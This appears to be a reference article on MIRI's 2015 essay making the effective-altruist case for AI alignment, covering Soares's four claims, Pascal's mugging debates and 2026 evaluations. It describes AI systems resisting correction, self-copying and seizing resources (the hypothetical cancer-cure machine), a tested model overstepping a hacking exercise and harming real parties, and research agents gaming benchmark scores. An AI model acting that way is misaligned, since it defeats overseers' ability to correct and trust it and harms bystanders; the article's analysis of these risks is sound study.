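# "AI and Effective Altruism" (2015): Nate Soares, Rob Bensinger and MIRI's case for prioritizing AI alignment

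## The essay, its authors and its occasion

*AI and Effective Altruism* is an essay by Rob Bensinger that appeared on 28 August 2015 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Bensinger argues that advanced AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) if nobody works to prevent one, and that early technical research can make such a catastrophe much less likely. He therefore defends AI safety research as a sound choice for people who want to do as much good as they can, rather than a bet on an unlikely danger. Readers often credit the essay to Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who had published the premises behind it a month earlier.

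### Effective altruism and its tests of a cause

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It has no central authority or formal membership, and its supporters disagree about where help goes furthest. They call the broad problems they choose between "cause areas". *Frequent questions & honest objections*, a page on the movement's introductory website, names three that people often focus on: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks such as those from AI.

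Effective altruists usually compare causes by three tests. Importance is how much is at stake, neglectedness is how few people and how little money are already devoted to the problem, and tractability is how much progress more work would bring. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates the tests with lead poisoning in *Strategic Cause Selection*. Lead causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, yet before 2024 philanthropists spent only about $10–15 million a year on it. Prevention also works. Blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric. Open Philanthropy's earlier writing, such as *Key questions about philanthropy, part 2*, called neglectedness "uncrowdedness", and MIRI's 2015 posts use that term too.

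These tests are harder to apply to AI risk than to lead. Researchers can count deaths from lead, but they have to judge the importance of AI risk from a forecast, because the catastrophe has not happened.

### MIRI in 2015

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. MIRI worked on its mathematical theory. Soares (2015) explained in *MIRI's Approach* that the institute chose its researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science and left politics and forecasting to others, although he also considered international coordination important.

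Soares proposed finding problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to program this computer, although researchers did know, in principle, how to write a program that maximizes a score. Such a program tries every simple hypothesis about where the score comes from, discards those that observation contradicts, and picks the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score well. Because each hypothesis is a black box, the program can read off a predicted score but cannot find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and estimate how much diamond there is. More computing power would not solve this problem, and MIRI wanted to work on problems of this kind.

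Soares then kept only the problems that met three criteria. Each had to be tractable, meaning mathematicians could make progress on it immediately; uncrowded, meaning ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it anyway; and critical, meaning people could not safely hand it to a machine before solving it themselves.

The institute was small. At the start of the summer it had three research fellows: co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) records that Jessica Taylor joined them on 1 August, so there were four when the essay appeared. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million.

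### Who wrote the essay

MIRI's blog lists the essay in Rob Bensinger's author archive. In *July 2015 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2015) introduced himself as MIRI's outreach coordinator and said he would write its updates from then on. The September newsletter, whose highlights the Future of Life Institute reproduced in *MIRI News* (2015), contains the sentence "Nate Soares and I wrote a series of blog posts" and names this essay as part of the series. That edition is unsigned, but the "I" is almost certainly Bensinger, who had taken over the newsletter two months earlier and whose name appears on the October edition.

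Readers understandably associate the essay with Soares. He led MIRI and launched the fundraiser that the series was part of, and his archive contains both posts the essay cites for its premises, *MIRI's Approach* and *Four Background Claims* (2015).

Soares may also have helped write the essay. In a 2018 update on MIRI's research, he explained that his byline on that post meant he endorsed it, had supplied many of the ideas and had written a decent number of the words, while colleagues had contributed the rest. He added that bylines on the blog had meant roughly this "for a while now", but did not say since when. If the custom already held in 2015, Soares and others could have shaped Bensinger's essay, but there is no record of who contributed what. It is sensible to credit Bensinger with the essay's arguments and Soares with the four claims about intelligence and AI on which it relies.

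### EA Global

The essay appeared a few hours before the Oxford session of EA Global, the movement's main conference series. In *Save the date for EA Global in August*, the organizers announced that in 2015 they were renaming the Effective Altruism Summit to EA Global and expanding it from one gathering to three. These took place at Google's campus in California (31 July to 2 August), in Melbourne (14 to 16 August) and at Oxford's Saïd Business School (28 to 30 August). The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the series, also dates it from 2015 and in *10 years of EA Global* (2025) counts 24 conferences since then.

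At the California session Soares sat on a panel about AI risk with four better-known or longer-established figures in the debate:

- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who had given $10 million for AI safety research earlier that year
- Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the subject to a wide public
- Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI and, since that summer, a research advisor to MIRI
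- Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI risk.

A photograph of the five illustrates Bensinger's essay. The second half answers an article by the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews, who had cited a remark Bostrom made on the panel.

Some people at the edges of the movement found the attention to AI hard to understand. Two weeks before the essay, Jeff Kaufman addressed an imagined newcomer in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015). The newcomer sees people campaigning against "death-by-evil-robots" with money that could have bought malaria nets, and decides that effective altruists are in effect burning it. Bensinger begins with the same contrast, asking what kind of conference would bring together MIRI and GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households in East Africa. The Oxford program was that broad. Fistula Foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University* reports a talk there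 on the charity's work for impoverished women in Africa and Asia.

### The 2015 fundraiser

The essay was also an appeal for money. It ended with a box for MIRI's summer fundraiser, and the launch announcement, *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), lists the essay among the posts MIRI wrote for the drive. MIRI set five targets instead of a single goal with matching funds, and told donors what it would do if it reached each one.

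| Target | Amount | What MIRI planned |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | $250,000 | Keep all current work going with a year of reserves; add one to three researchers |
| Accelerated growth | $500,000 | Expand to about ten core researchers; take on side projects such as hiring one or two type theorists |
| Taking MIRI to the next level | $1.5 million | Recruit top mathematicians from around the world with more competitive offers |
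| Bolstering our fundamentals | $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, host specialized conferences, extend the reserves |
| A new MIRI | $6 million | Start further research teams with very different approaches to alignment |

Soares (2015) reported on the effective altruists' online forum that the fundraiser had brought in a final total of $631,957 from 263 donors, or about $2,400 each on average. This passed the second target but fell well short of the third. It was MIRI's largest fundraiser to that point. According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), its summer drives over the previous five years had raised an average of $340,000.

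How much the essay contributed to this is unknown. It came out three days before the drive closed, and by the morning of the last day MIRI had already raised $543,373.

Bensinger was raising money for his employer, so he had a reason to present the problem it works on as urgent, which matters when weighing his estimate of the danger. But he also tells people who doubt the forecast not to give, which is unusual in a fundraising post.

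### MIRI's ties to effective altruism

In the first half of the essay, Bensinger connects MIRI to effective altruism by explaining that both use the same kind of criteria to decide what to work on. He starts from the view that scientific and technological advances have been, and will remain, among the largest influences on human welfare. Research that automates intellectual work is therefore likely to have an unusually large effect, good or bad. Within that field, MIRI looks for theoretical problems that are tractable and neglected.

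The parallel holds, though more loosely than he suggests. Effective altruists use their tests to compare whole causes, such as malaria and AI, while Soares uses his filters to sort questions within a field MIRI has already chosen. He calls a problem "critical" when people cannot delegate it to machines, which is different from how much is at stake. Bensinger puts AI ahead of malaria because of an earlier step, his belief about how much AI will change and how badly it could go. A person can accept all of MIRI's criteria and still reject that belief.

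Bensinger also points to staff and funding links between MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, Soares's predecessor as executive director, had left MIRI in June to look into nutrition science and other possible areas for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also helped fund an AI safety grant program run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Bensinger had told newsletter readers in July that MIRI won $250,000 over three years from that program. Staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had made criticisms of MIRI's work that Bensinger calls extremely useful, and they had themselves chosen to investigate AI, for reasons that partly overlapped with MIRI's.

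From this he concludes that the usual division of the movement into far-future, animal welfare, global poverty and "meta" causes (the last meaning work that supports the other three) has always been somewhat artificial. His evidence is a list of people who cross the lines:

- Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, which promotes donations against poverty, and was a leading scholar of existential risk.
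- Peter Singer became famous for his writing on both global poverty and animal welfare.
- David Pearce, a strong advocate for animals, was best known for his ideas about the future.
- Anna Salamon ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a "meta" organization, after working as a researcher at MIRI.

The list does show that the same habits of reasoning can lead one person to several causes. It is less relevant to a donor's choice, because a dollar given to MIRI cannot also buy a malaria net. Many effective altruists took the divisions seriously for that reason, or out of loyalty to a cause. One reader of the organizers' announcement was sad that the California session fell on the same weekend as the National Animal Rights Conference, since people generally counted animal activism among the "four primary cause areas".

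Bensinger notes that most effective altruists work on problems other than AI, and he calls MIRI's approach "far from the only plausible way" to have an outsized effect on human welfare. He does not tell every effective altruist to put AI first, and he expects those who strongly disagree with MIRI about the likely course of AI to work on something else. He says MIRI's staff would also turn to other urgent research if they thought the risks from AI very unlikely to arise.

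This argument differs from the one MIRI had offered effective altruists two years before. In a 2013 post, Muehlhauser started from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis that what matters most, in expectation, is how humanity's descendants fare over millions of years and more. He added that superintelligent machines would largely determine this. He called the result a sketch and listed several ways it might fail. Bensinger rests his case on the probability of a catastrophe and makes no appeal to the size of the far future, so his case depends much more on whether Soares's claims about AI are right.

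## Soares's premises about AI and his defence of funding safety research

Bensinger's essay cites Soares's claims about AI without arguing for them at length. Soares had set them out in July 2015 in *Four Background Claims*, on MIRI's blog, where he paired each claim with opposing views and short replies. The argument for worrying about AI depends on each claim. It fails if machines cannot exceed human intelligence, would have little influence if they did, or would turn out benevolent anyway.

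### The four claims

Soares's first claim is that humans have general intelligence, meaning an ability to solve problems and achieve goals in many different areas. He credits versions of the opposing view to the economist Robin Hanson. On that view, the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules, so computers will keep improving at separate tasks such as chess or driving but never become generally capable. Soares replies that people readily master subjects their ancestors never encountered, and that whatever parts the mind has, together they make humans far more adaptable than chimpanzees. Because the two species shared an ancestor only a few million years ago, he thinks engineers may need only a fairly short list of insights to build general intelligence.

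The second claim is that machines could become much more intelligent than any human. Soares considers three objections: that brains do something computers cannot copy, that general intelligence is too complicated for anyone to program for many centuries, and that humans are already close to the physical limit. The objection about complexity is the most serious, because it would make work in 2015 pointless even if superhuman machines were possible. Soares replies that the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which left little time for natural selection to add anything very complicated. He concludes that most of the building blocks of general intelligence must already have existed in chimpanzees.

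That reply shows that the last step was small, but not that engineers can easily reproduce everything before it, which took evolution far longer. Soares acknowledges that someone could expect even mouse-level intelligence to take centuries, and he falls back on the rapid progress of AI research. He answers the idea of a physical limit more strongly, arguing that a computer could in principle run a simulated brain thousands of times faster than a living one.

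The third claim is that the decisions of such machines would shape the future. The rival view is that no AI system could out-compete humanity as a whole, so it would have to trade with people and fit into their economy. Soares agrees that a machine would start by trading. One built to collect stamps, for example, would first earn money to buy them. But he argues that trade is worthwhile only while it brings in more than taking the resources, and that a machine with a large enough technological lead could take them. He points out that technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals, and that humans coordinate slowly.

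Soares calls this the most uncertain of the four claims, although he still expects the answer to be "a clear 'yes'". The answer depends largely on whether one system pulls far ahead of the others. A month earlier, in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, an online Q&A with effective altruists, Soares (2015) said he fairly strongly expected a "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from human-level to far superhuman AI. He reasoned that a system better than people at designing AI, with access to its own software and new hardware, would quickly improve itself. He also said that if developers shared early designs openly and the first algorithms were very inefficient, many systems might advance in step, and no single one would dominate.

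The fourth claim is that highly intelligent machines will not be beneficial by default. Soares expects an intelligent machine to work out what people want, but denies that it would therefore want the same thing. He thus accepts half of the rival view, which holds that a smarter AI should understand human values better and act on them, because people have become more peaceful and tolerant as they have become smarter.

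### The cancer-cure example

Soares explains the difference with the example of a machine programmed to carry out whatever plans it predicts will lead to a world without cancer. One part of the machine predicts the results of possible actions. Another ranks those results by whether cancer is gone, and the machine takes the action with the highest-ranked result.

If the quickest way to cure cancer includes kidnapping people for experiments, the machine kidnaps them, because the ranking takes no account of kidnapping. If its designers try to change its goal, it predicts that the change would delay the cure, and it resists them. It would rewrite its own goal only if it predicted that doing so would help cure cancer. Greater intelligence makes its predictions more accurate but doesn't change the ranking, so the machine could understand that its designers were horrified and still carry on.

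In the fundraiser announcement, Soares (2015) extended the example. The machine makes backup copies of itself, then strips the planet of resources to build more computers for studying proteins. This scenario depends on both the third and fourth claims, since a badly chosen goal leads to catastrophe only if the machine is powerful enough to overcome resistance.

*MIRI's Approach*, the companion post on MIRI's blog, describes a small real example. In 2002 two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. This technically satisfied the researchers' test, but the circuit would have been useless anywhere else. They would never have discovered the problem if they had tested designs only in a simulation that left out radio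 signals. The example supports Soares's point that a search can succeed in ways its designers did not foresee, but not his claim that a machine would resist correction, which he derives from reasoning alone.

### Neglectedness

Even if all four claims are true, they show only that AI is important. A donor would still need to know how likely a catastrophe is, whether other people are already working on the problem, and whether more money would help.

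Neglectedness was the easiest of these to show in 2015. Soares contrasted the billions of dollars going into AI capabilities with the comparatively small effort on safety, and GiveWell's figures support his claim. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of the main organizations working on the problem, had a budget about as small as MIRI's.

Some of what Soares told effective altruists in June weakens the argument that they should give to MIRI because AI safety is neglected. When someone asked which part of reducing existential risk most needed people, he named policy work and international coordination, which MIRI left to others. He also said MIRI was then short of talented researchers, not money, although he expected it to need money again by the end of the year.

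### Soares's answer to Peter Hurford

Another participant asked Soares to respond to Peter Hurford, an effective altruist who doubted that donors should rely on unproven causes and preferred charities with measured results. Soares began by denying that AI alignment was speculative. He asked readers to imagine 1942, when Manhattan Project physicists were working out how to build an atomic bomb. Someone suggests studying how to contain nuclear reactions so that people can later use the energy safely. Soares argued that nobody would call that speculative, because others were already building the technology. He thought a critic could dismiss AI alignment only by believing that AI will never work or that it will be safe by default, and he found both arguments flimsy.

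The analogy is a good answer to people who find the subject strange, but it is weaker as evidence that early work will be useful, because physicists knew by 1942 what process they had to contain. AI researchers in 2015 had no design for a generally intelligent machine, and in the same session Soares said that one of the most important unknowns was how many major insights were still missing.

On the comparison with malaria, Soares agreed that it is hard to weigh the safety of a powerful future technology against children who are dying now, and said the only way he knew to do it was to calculate. From rough calculations, he concluded that "AI alignment is further behind than the globe is poor". He never published them, so readers cannot see what probability of catastrophe he assumed, how much he thought a donation would reduce it, or how he valued future lives. Hurford had warned about calculations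 of this kind, noting that a published estimate for deworming, a far better-studied intervention, had been wrong by a factor of about 100. This is the weakest part of Soares's defense, because his only direct comparison of the two uses of a donor's money rests on unpublished calculations.

Hurford also thought that people rarely influence the distant future as they intend. Soares said this was the wrong comparison for MIRI's work, because people are bad at producing large social changes on purpose but have often succeeded in building mathematical foundations for a new field. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did so for computing, Claude Shannon for information theory and Andrey Kolmogorov, to a fair extent, for probability.

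These are famous successes, and Soares did not count the failures. He said he would welcome an attempt to measure the claim. Elsewhere in the session he mentioned that people had studied decision theory for centuries, and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out) for decades, without solving the parts that AI alignment needs. A theorem reduces the risk only if AI developers use it, and persuading them to use it is a social problem, which he admits is a kind of problem people handle badly.

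Soares answered the objection that MIRI was unlikely to solve alignment by arguing that low odds for any one team are a reason to fund more teams. That follows if the teams try different approaches and at least one has a reasonable chance. More teams would help little if they all shared a mistaken assumption or if the problem were too hard for anyone to solve at the time.

Soares also rejected the charge that MIRI's researchers had no feedback, since they can quickly learn from a proof that an idea is wrong. For example, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had proposed a formal definition of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals, and MIRI's Benja Fallenstein found a way to blackmail such an agent. But researchers cannot learn from a proof whether their mathematical model resembles the AI that engineers will eventually build, and Soares accepted that critics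 could reasonably question whether a safe AI needs a theory of logical uncertainty.

A commenter in the discussion, evidently Hurford, narrowed the disagreement. The commenter regretted having talked about "unproven" causes and said the real concern was whether people could work on a cause experimentally and with tight feedback, a standard MIRI met in some ways but not in others. Another participant observed that mathematicians can advance step by step without running experiments, so MIRI's work might offer the feedback without the experiments.

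A questioner whom Soares addressed as Wei objected that ordinary AI researchers might succeed by trial and error, which would make MIRI's theory irrelevant, or might use MIRI's published ideas to build dangerous systems sooner. Soares accepted that his research could speed up AI, but said he would still choose ten years of work on solid foundations over twenty years in which researchers spent nineteen on improvised methods and one on patches. He argued that the default path leads almost entirely to unsafe AI, so faster progress would do harm mostly by bringing forward losses that would have happened anyway. This answer depends on a very strong version of the fourth claim, because if AI developed in the ordinary way has a decent chance of turning out well, speeding it up puts much more at risk.

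### AI capabilities since 2015

Asked when AI would arrive, Soares gave a 90% range of perhaps 5 to 80 years, assuming no global catastrophe, and added, "That is to say, I don't know." The range runs from about 2020 to 2095, so almost any pace of progress by 2026 would have been consistent with it.

The second claim looks much stronger than it did. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, work out how to train an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to behave better. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one brought Opus to 65% on an audit covering ten kinds of misbehavior, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. It is no longer plausible that machines will need centuries to match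 people at difficult intellectual work. The modular view also looks weaker, because developers now use the same family of models for hacking tests and AI research. These developments don't show that machines already surpass people in every area, or that they can reach the extreme levels Soares had in mind.

His third claim depends more on what happens when AI speeds up AI research. *When AI Accelerates AI*, a post MIRI published a week after the four claims and probably written by Bensinger, argues that machines able to match human scientists would likely cause such a speedup or result from one. Researchers who waited until advanced AI looked close might then have too little time to make it safe.

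Anthropic now assesses this risk in its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an independent evaluation, agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of mid-July. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Crossing that threshold would still fall far short of the decisive advantage that Soares described. The risk is also becoming harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's assessment, reports that the models had reached the ceiling of the company's best task-based tests.

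### Trained models and the fourth claim

Soares supports his fourth claim by saying that "computers do exactly what you programmed them to do", whatever their designers intended. This describes modern AI poorly. To make a language model, developers write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the model's outputs score well. The computer follows the training program exactly, but nobody has specified what the finished model will try to do.

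The cancer-curing machine therefore probably doesn't describe current systems well. A model that has learned from human writing usually interprets a request with some common sense and does not treat one sentence as its only goal. But training can also produce tendencies that nobody chose. Soares's argument about this danger has held up better than his argument about programming. He warned in *MIRI's Approach* that researchers were improving neural networks without a solid idea of what went on inside them.

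Tests in 2026 produced behavior that resembles his example in one respect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers this and three other incidents, Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

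The conditions were unusual, because the testers had given the model a hacking task and deliberately connected it to the internet with its cyber safeguards switched off. These models also do not show what happens "by default", because Anthropic trains them to behave well. *When AI Accelerates AI* restates the fourth claim as a prediction about what will happen if developers work only on capability and neglect safety. Still, Anthropic had described both faults in documents about earlier models, so its training had not removed problems it already knew about.

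In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, partly because its models probably lack strong covert capabilities and are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behavior. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

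The reviewers' reason for agreeing with the rating matters more to the fourth claim than the rating itself. If models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection will weaken as they improve, as Soares would expect. But the reviewers found only that Anthropic could not confidently rule out severe misalignment, which is much weaker than Soares's prediction that things will go badly by default.

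### Progress on alignment

There is now direct evidence that alignment work can produce results. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor and shared their results.

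The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered on each benchmark:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A score of 1 means the method eliminated the problem on that benchmark, and 0 means it made no improvement. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that scored 0 on any benchmark also scored 0 overall.

The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. These ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while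 each winning agent method had the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

This supports Soares's general view that people can make progress on alignment, but it offers little support for his argument about mathematical foundations, a program MIRI later scaled back. The agents succeeded by running many quick experiments with measurable results, an approach much closer to the standard Hurford wanted.

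It also bears on *When AI Accelerates AI*, which considers handing safety research to AI systems but predicts that people will need to make a special effort if they are to do this safely before they can delegate a comparable amount of capabilities work. Chen and colleagues share part of that concern. Their agents need a benchmark to improve against, so the agents cannot fix a failure that nobody has yet identified. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, and a system that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the scoring itself. Some dangerous behavior may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow. The researchers warn that alignment could then keep improving and still fall behind capabilities.

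## Is the case a bet on a tiny probability?

### Matthews's charge

Dylan Matthews attended the California session of EA Global and explained in Vox in August 2015 why it had worried him. The opening of his article also appears in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to the danger from AI. He complained partly about who belonged to the movement, but he also objected to the arithmetic in the argument for prioritizing AI.

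Scott Alexander (2015) quotes the passage at length in *Stop Adding Zeroes*. Matthews took his numbers from Bostrom, who estimated that 10⁵² future lives of 100 years each are possible if people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains on computers. Bostrom gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct. He still found that lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually multiply out to 10³⁰ lives, but the error doesn't change his conclusion because such details matter little when the stakes are this large.

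Matthews replied that people make up the probabilities. A gift of $1,000 to MIRI might lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an immense number of expected lives, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save far less than one expected life. He did not believe anyone could tell which. Attendees had told him, in remarks excerpted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk outweighed fighting poverty. By that logic, Matthews wrote, people should also pay a wizard who demands $10 for a spell to prevent human extinction.

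A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) had already accused people who worry about unfriendly AI of the same fallacy, and pointed out that some of the most vocal of them had been the first to identify it.

### Yudkowsky's puzzle

The fallacy is called Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

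The stranger is almost certainly lying. But the expected loss is the number of deaths multiplied by the probability that the threat is real, so the listener can ignore the threat only by assigning it a probability as small as the number is large. Yudkowsky could not find a principled way to do that. In the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer, and a very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3. The stranger can therefore increase the number of threatened deaths much faster than the threat becomes less probable.

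Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried that an AI without the human instinct to laugh off such threats might give in. He had no solution and invited philosophers to find one. Matthews had credited the scenario to Bostrom. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, Ryan Carey (2015) pointed out that Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had invented it and had presented it as an unresolved puzzle, not as advice.

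### Bensinger's reply

In the second half of MIRI's essay, Bensinger says the institute's case rests on catastrophe being probable, and he denies that it reasons like the mugger's victim. He says a common picture misrepresents MIRI by having effective altruists choose between likely crises for the global poor, moderately likely ones for animals, and catastrophes that are very unlikely but still worth investigating. He tells effective altruists not to donate "just in case".

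He never says how high the probability is. "High-probability" could mean 20% or 90%, and readers have little besides Soares's four claims to check it against.

In a footnote, Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's 2013 statement that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. Yudkowsky argued that several technologies could plausibly decide humanity's future, so anyone drawn to a cause with a tiny chance of mattering should be able to find another with equal stakes and better odds. That advice is useful for choosing among existential risks, but it does not help someone choose between AI and malaria nets, the choice that troubled Matthews.

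Bensinger compares supporting MIRI to putting part of each paycheck into a child's college fund, rather than to buying a series of lottery tickets. Any particular $100 is unlikely to change the child's career, but it can still be a wise investment. Similarly, no single charity will stop global warming, but people still have good reason to support charities that work on it. He expects other groups to build on MIRI's early results and eventually use them in designing AI systems.

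He also clarifies the remark by Bostrom that Matthews had cited. On the California panel, Bostrom said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference on AI risk, rather than a "medium" or "high" one. Matthews and others apparently thought he meant that catastrophe was unlikely. When Bensinger asked him, Bostrom explained that he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

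Finally, Bensinger forecasts that catastrophe is highly probable if AI research continues on its 2015 course, but not necessarily if alignment becomes one of the field's main concerns alongside capabilities. This condition makes the forecast hard to check. The leading AI companies now do their own alignment research, so the field may no longer be on its 2015 course, and a good outcome would not prove him wrong.

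### Three different probabilities

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three quantities. The first is the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if nobody does more to prevent it. The second is how much a whole field of researchers could lower that risk. The third is the marginal difference, which is the much smaller change that one more person, team or donation makes.

Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, put numbers on these in December 2015. He imagined someone who believes there is a 10% chance that people will create a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that researchers can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. In his example, five suitable people who devote their careers to the problem would raise the chance of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. Wiblin considered this plausible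 because five people would increase the existing effort by 20%, which implies that only about 25 people were working on the problem at the time.

| Quantity | Value implied by Wiblin's example |
|---|---|
| Baseline risk | At most 10%, if a superintelligence without a safety solution always causes catastrophe |
| Reduction by the whole field | Up to 3 percentage points (10% × 30%) |
| Marginal difference of the team | 0.03 percentage points (10% × 0.3%) |
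| Marginal difference of each member | 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000 |

The attendees who annoyed Matthews were talking about marginal difference. Bensinger answers mainly with baseline risk. Each can be right about a different number.

Wiblin said it would be reasonable to find his figures far too optimistic, and he had once guessed much lower. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012), he put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He thought a talented person who spent a lifetime trying to avert a major global catastrophe had a chance 10 to 100 times lower. That gives a range from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, and even the highest of these odds is about 60 times lower than the figure in his 2015 example.

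### Does a high baseline risk answer the charge?

Elliott Thornley, who uses decision theory to design safer AI agents, argued in April 2026 that work on AI safety can be a bet on a tiny probability even if the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)" in slang, is high. His post is titled *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*.

Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for a passerby's wallet. The passerby thinks this is absurdly unlikely to work and suspects a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it cannot be one, because the probability of hell is 50%. Nobody should find this persuasive, since handing over the wallet would almost certainly not change that probability.

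This is a sound objection to arguing that the case is not a Pascal's mugging just because catastrophe is probable, and people still argue that way. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and the post concludes that people reason about probabilities like these all the time. A reader who works in the field replied that a typical person's influence on the risk might still be tiny.

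Bensinger had anticipated some of this. His college-fund analogy and Bostrom's comparison with a campaign are both about marginal difference. Bensinger also quotes a test from Yudkowsky, who accepts that an extra dollar raises the probability of success only very slightly, as it must in any large project that either succeeds or fails. Yudkowsky would call the reasoning Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working.

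Giving Thornley's stranger the wallet fails this test however likely hell is, because it does not contribute to a larger effort with decent prospects. AI safety passes if the field as a whole has a reasonable chance of lowering the risk. Bensinger's case therefore depends on how much the whole field could reduce the risk. He says that work on safety could significantly reduce the probability of disaster, but he does not estimate by how much.

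Comparing alignment research to a college fund also makes the investment look safer than it is. Parents can see the balance grow, and a half-full fund still pays for some of the tuition, whereas a partial solution to alignment might protect nobody. An election is a better comparison, because a candidate who falls just short wins nothing, but each vote still has some chance of deciding the result.

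Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives more examples of small contributions that people sensibly make. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, so a pilot would probably never need the training for engine failure, yet few people think the training foolish. Lewis suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the odds are 1 in a million or better, but admits that even this threshold may be too strict, since people can divide any joint effort until each part looks negligible. Wiblin made a similar point in 2012, that a fixed cut-off might require one person to refuse a project that a group of 100 people ought to accept.

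Thornley also believes that an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough to matter, on the grounds that almost anyone can reach presidents and the heads of AI companies through about four links of acquaintance. This is weak evidence, because billions of other people are about as close to those leaders, some of them pushing in the opposite direction, and a short chain of acquaintances does not show how much influence a person has on the leader at the other end.

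### Where the numbers come from

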